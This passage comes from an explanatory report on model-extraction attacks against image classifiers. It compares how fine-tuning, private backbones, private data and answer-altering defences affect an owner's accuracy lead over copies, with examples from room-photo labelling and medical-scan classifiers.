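Full fine-tuning can improve the owner's accuracy and widen the owner's lead over a copy. Raj and Varma's results allow 18 comparisons between linear probing and full fine-tuning with the same backbone and task, and the lead was wider after full fine-tuning in 17 of them. The ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 went from 2.2 points behind its copy to 4.4 points ahead, and the ResNet-50 scene classifier's lead grew from 11.9 points to 34.5. The exception was ViT-B/16 on Indoor-67, where the lead fell from 36.2 points to 33.4.

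Agreement also rose in most of these comparisons. An owner who looked only at agreement would have concluded that full fine-tuning made the classifier less secure, even though it had put the owner further ahead of a rival.

With full fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 had the widest lead on both CIFAR-10 (6.9 points) and Caltech-256 (37.6 points). It was also the most accurate victim on Caltech-256 and within a tenth of a point of the most accurate on CIFAR-10. On Indoor-67, again the exception, ResNet-34 had the widest lead (37.1 points), although it was eight points less accurate than ViT-S/16, whose lead was 31.5. Raj and Varma's copier trained only the head, so these leads might be narrower against a copier who also trained every layer.

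A private backbone could widen the lead further, because the copier would lack suitable features. In Wang and colleagues' StolenLoRA experiments, the owner's bird classifier beat a copy with the same backbone by 15 points and a copy with a different backbone by 38. But a private backbone has to be at least as good as the public ones, or the owner is again giving up accuracy. Public backbones keep improving, and matching them takes a very large collection of images. The expense makes most sense for an owner that already has a large collection unlike any public one, such as a satellite company.

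Private data can protect an owner even when the backbone is public. Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 show how much this protection depends on the copier's images. The table gives the accuracy lead of the pretrained ResNet-34, their most accurate victim, over ResNet-18 copies.

| Copier's images | Lead after 5,000 queries (points) | Lead after 45,000 queries (points) |
|---|---|---|
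| CIFAR-10, the victim's own source | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| CINIC-10, with the same ten classes | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Pictures from an image generator | 25.2 | 23.3 |

When the copier used generated pictures, nine times as many queries narrowed the lead by less than two points. A rival in this position might not realise how poor the copy was, because it was 97.7% accurate on generated pictures held back for testing but only 73.8% on real ones.

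But the owner can't assume that generated pictures will be this poor. The pictures in this experiment came from an older version of Stable Diffusion, and Wang and colleagues copied an indoor-scene classifier much more closely using pictures they generated.

### Room photographs and medical scans

A company that sells scene labels to property websites mainly has to stay ahead of rivals. It should fully fine-tune several strong backbones and choose among them by accuracy and lead over rivals. A private backbone would probably cost more than the company could recover. Keeping its photographs private would also do little, because anyone can collect or generate pictures of kitchens. Corrections from customers may be more valuable, especially for rooms the classifier often confuses, because a rival who copies the classifier won't have them to improve the next version.

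Lower accuracy in a cancer classifier harms patients as well as the seller's sales. RadFormer would miss about 71 of every 1,000 cancers at the rate in its test, while a classifier that found 83% of cancers would miss 170.

Raj and colleagues used a simplified version of RadFormer to test three defences that alter a classifier's answers. They copied the model in three ways under each defence. The table shows the most accurate copy in each case, with accuracy in percent and the lead in percentage points.

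| Defence | Owner's accuracy | Best copy's accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.34 | 75.40 | 13.9 |
| Maximum angular deviation | 80.32 | 78.68 | 1.6 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 88.52 | 72.95 | 15.6 |
| Gradient redirection | 86.88 | 79.50 | 7.4 |

Maximum angular deviation lowered the owner's accuracy by nine points and nearly eliminated the lead. Adaptive misinformation was the only defence that widened the lead, but only by 1.6 points, or about two images in the small test set.

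Raj and colleagues also used 5,000 label-only queries to copy a classifier that sorts lung ultrasound images into COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy. The confidentiality of patients' scans may protect this classifier's owner better. The original was 89.9% accurate and the three copies were between 63.9% and 66.0% accurate, so the original led the best copy by about 24 points. The copy that agreed with the original most often, on 71.2% of images, was the least accurate of the three. It recognised only 33% of the COVID-19 images, compared with the original's 83%, so few hospitals would accept it as a replacement.

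The company also has to protect the patients whose scans it used for training. Before selling access, it can test its classifier for membership inference, especially on the most exposed records. If the test finds a problem, Jagielski and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the model, typically by adding noise during training. This often lowers accuracy, so the company may still have to choose between accuracy and its patients' privacy.
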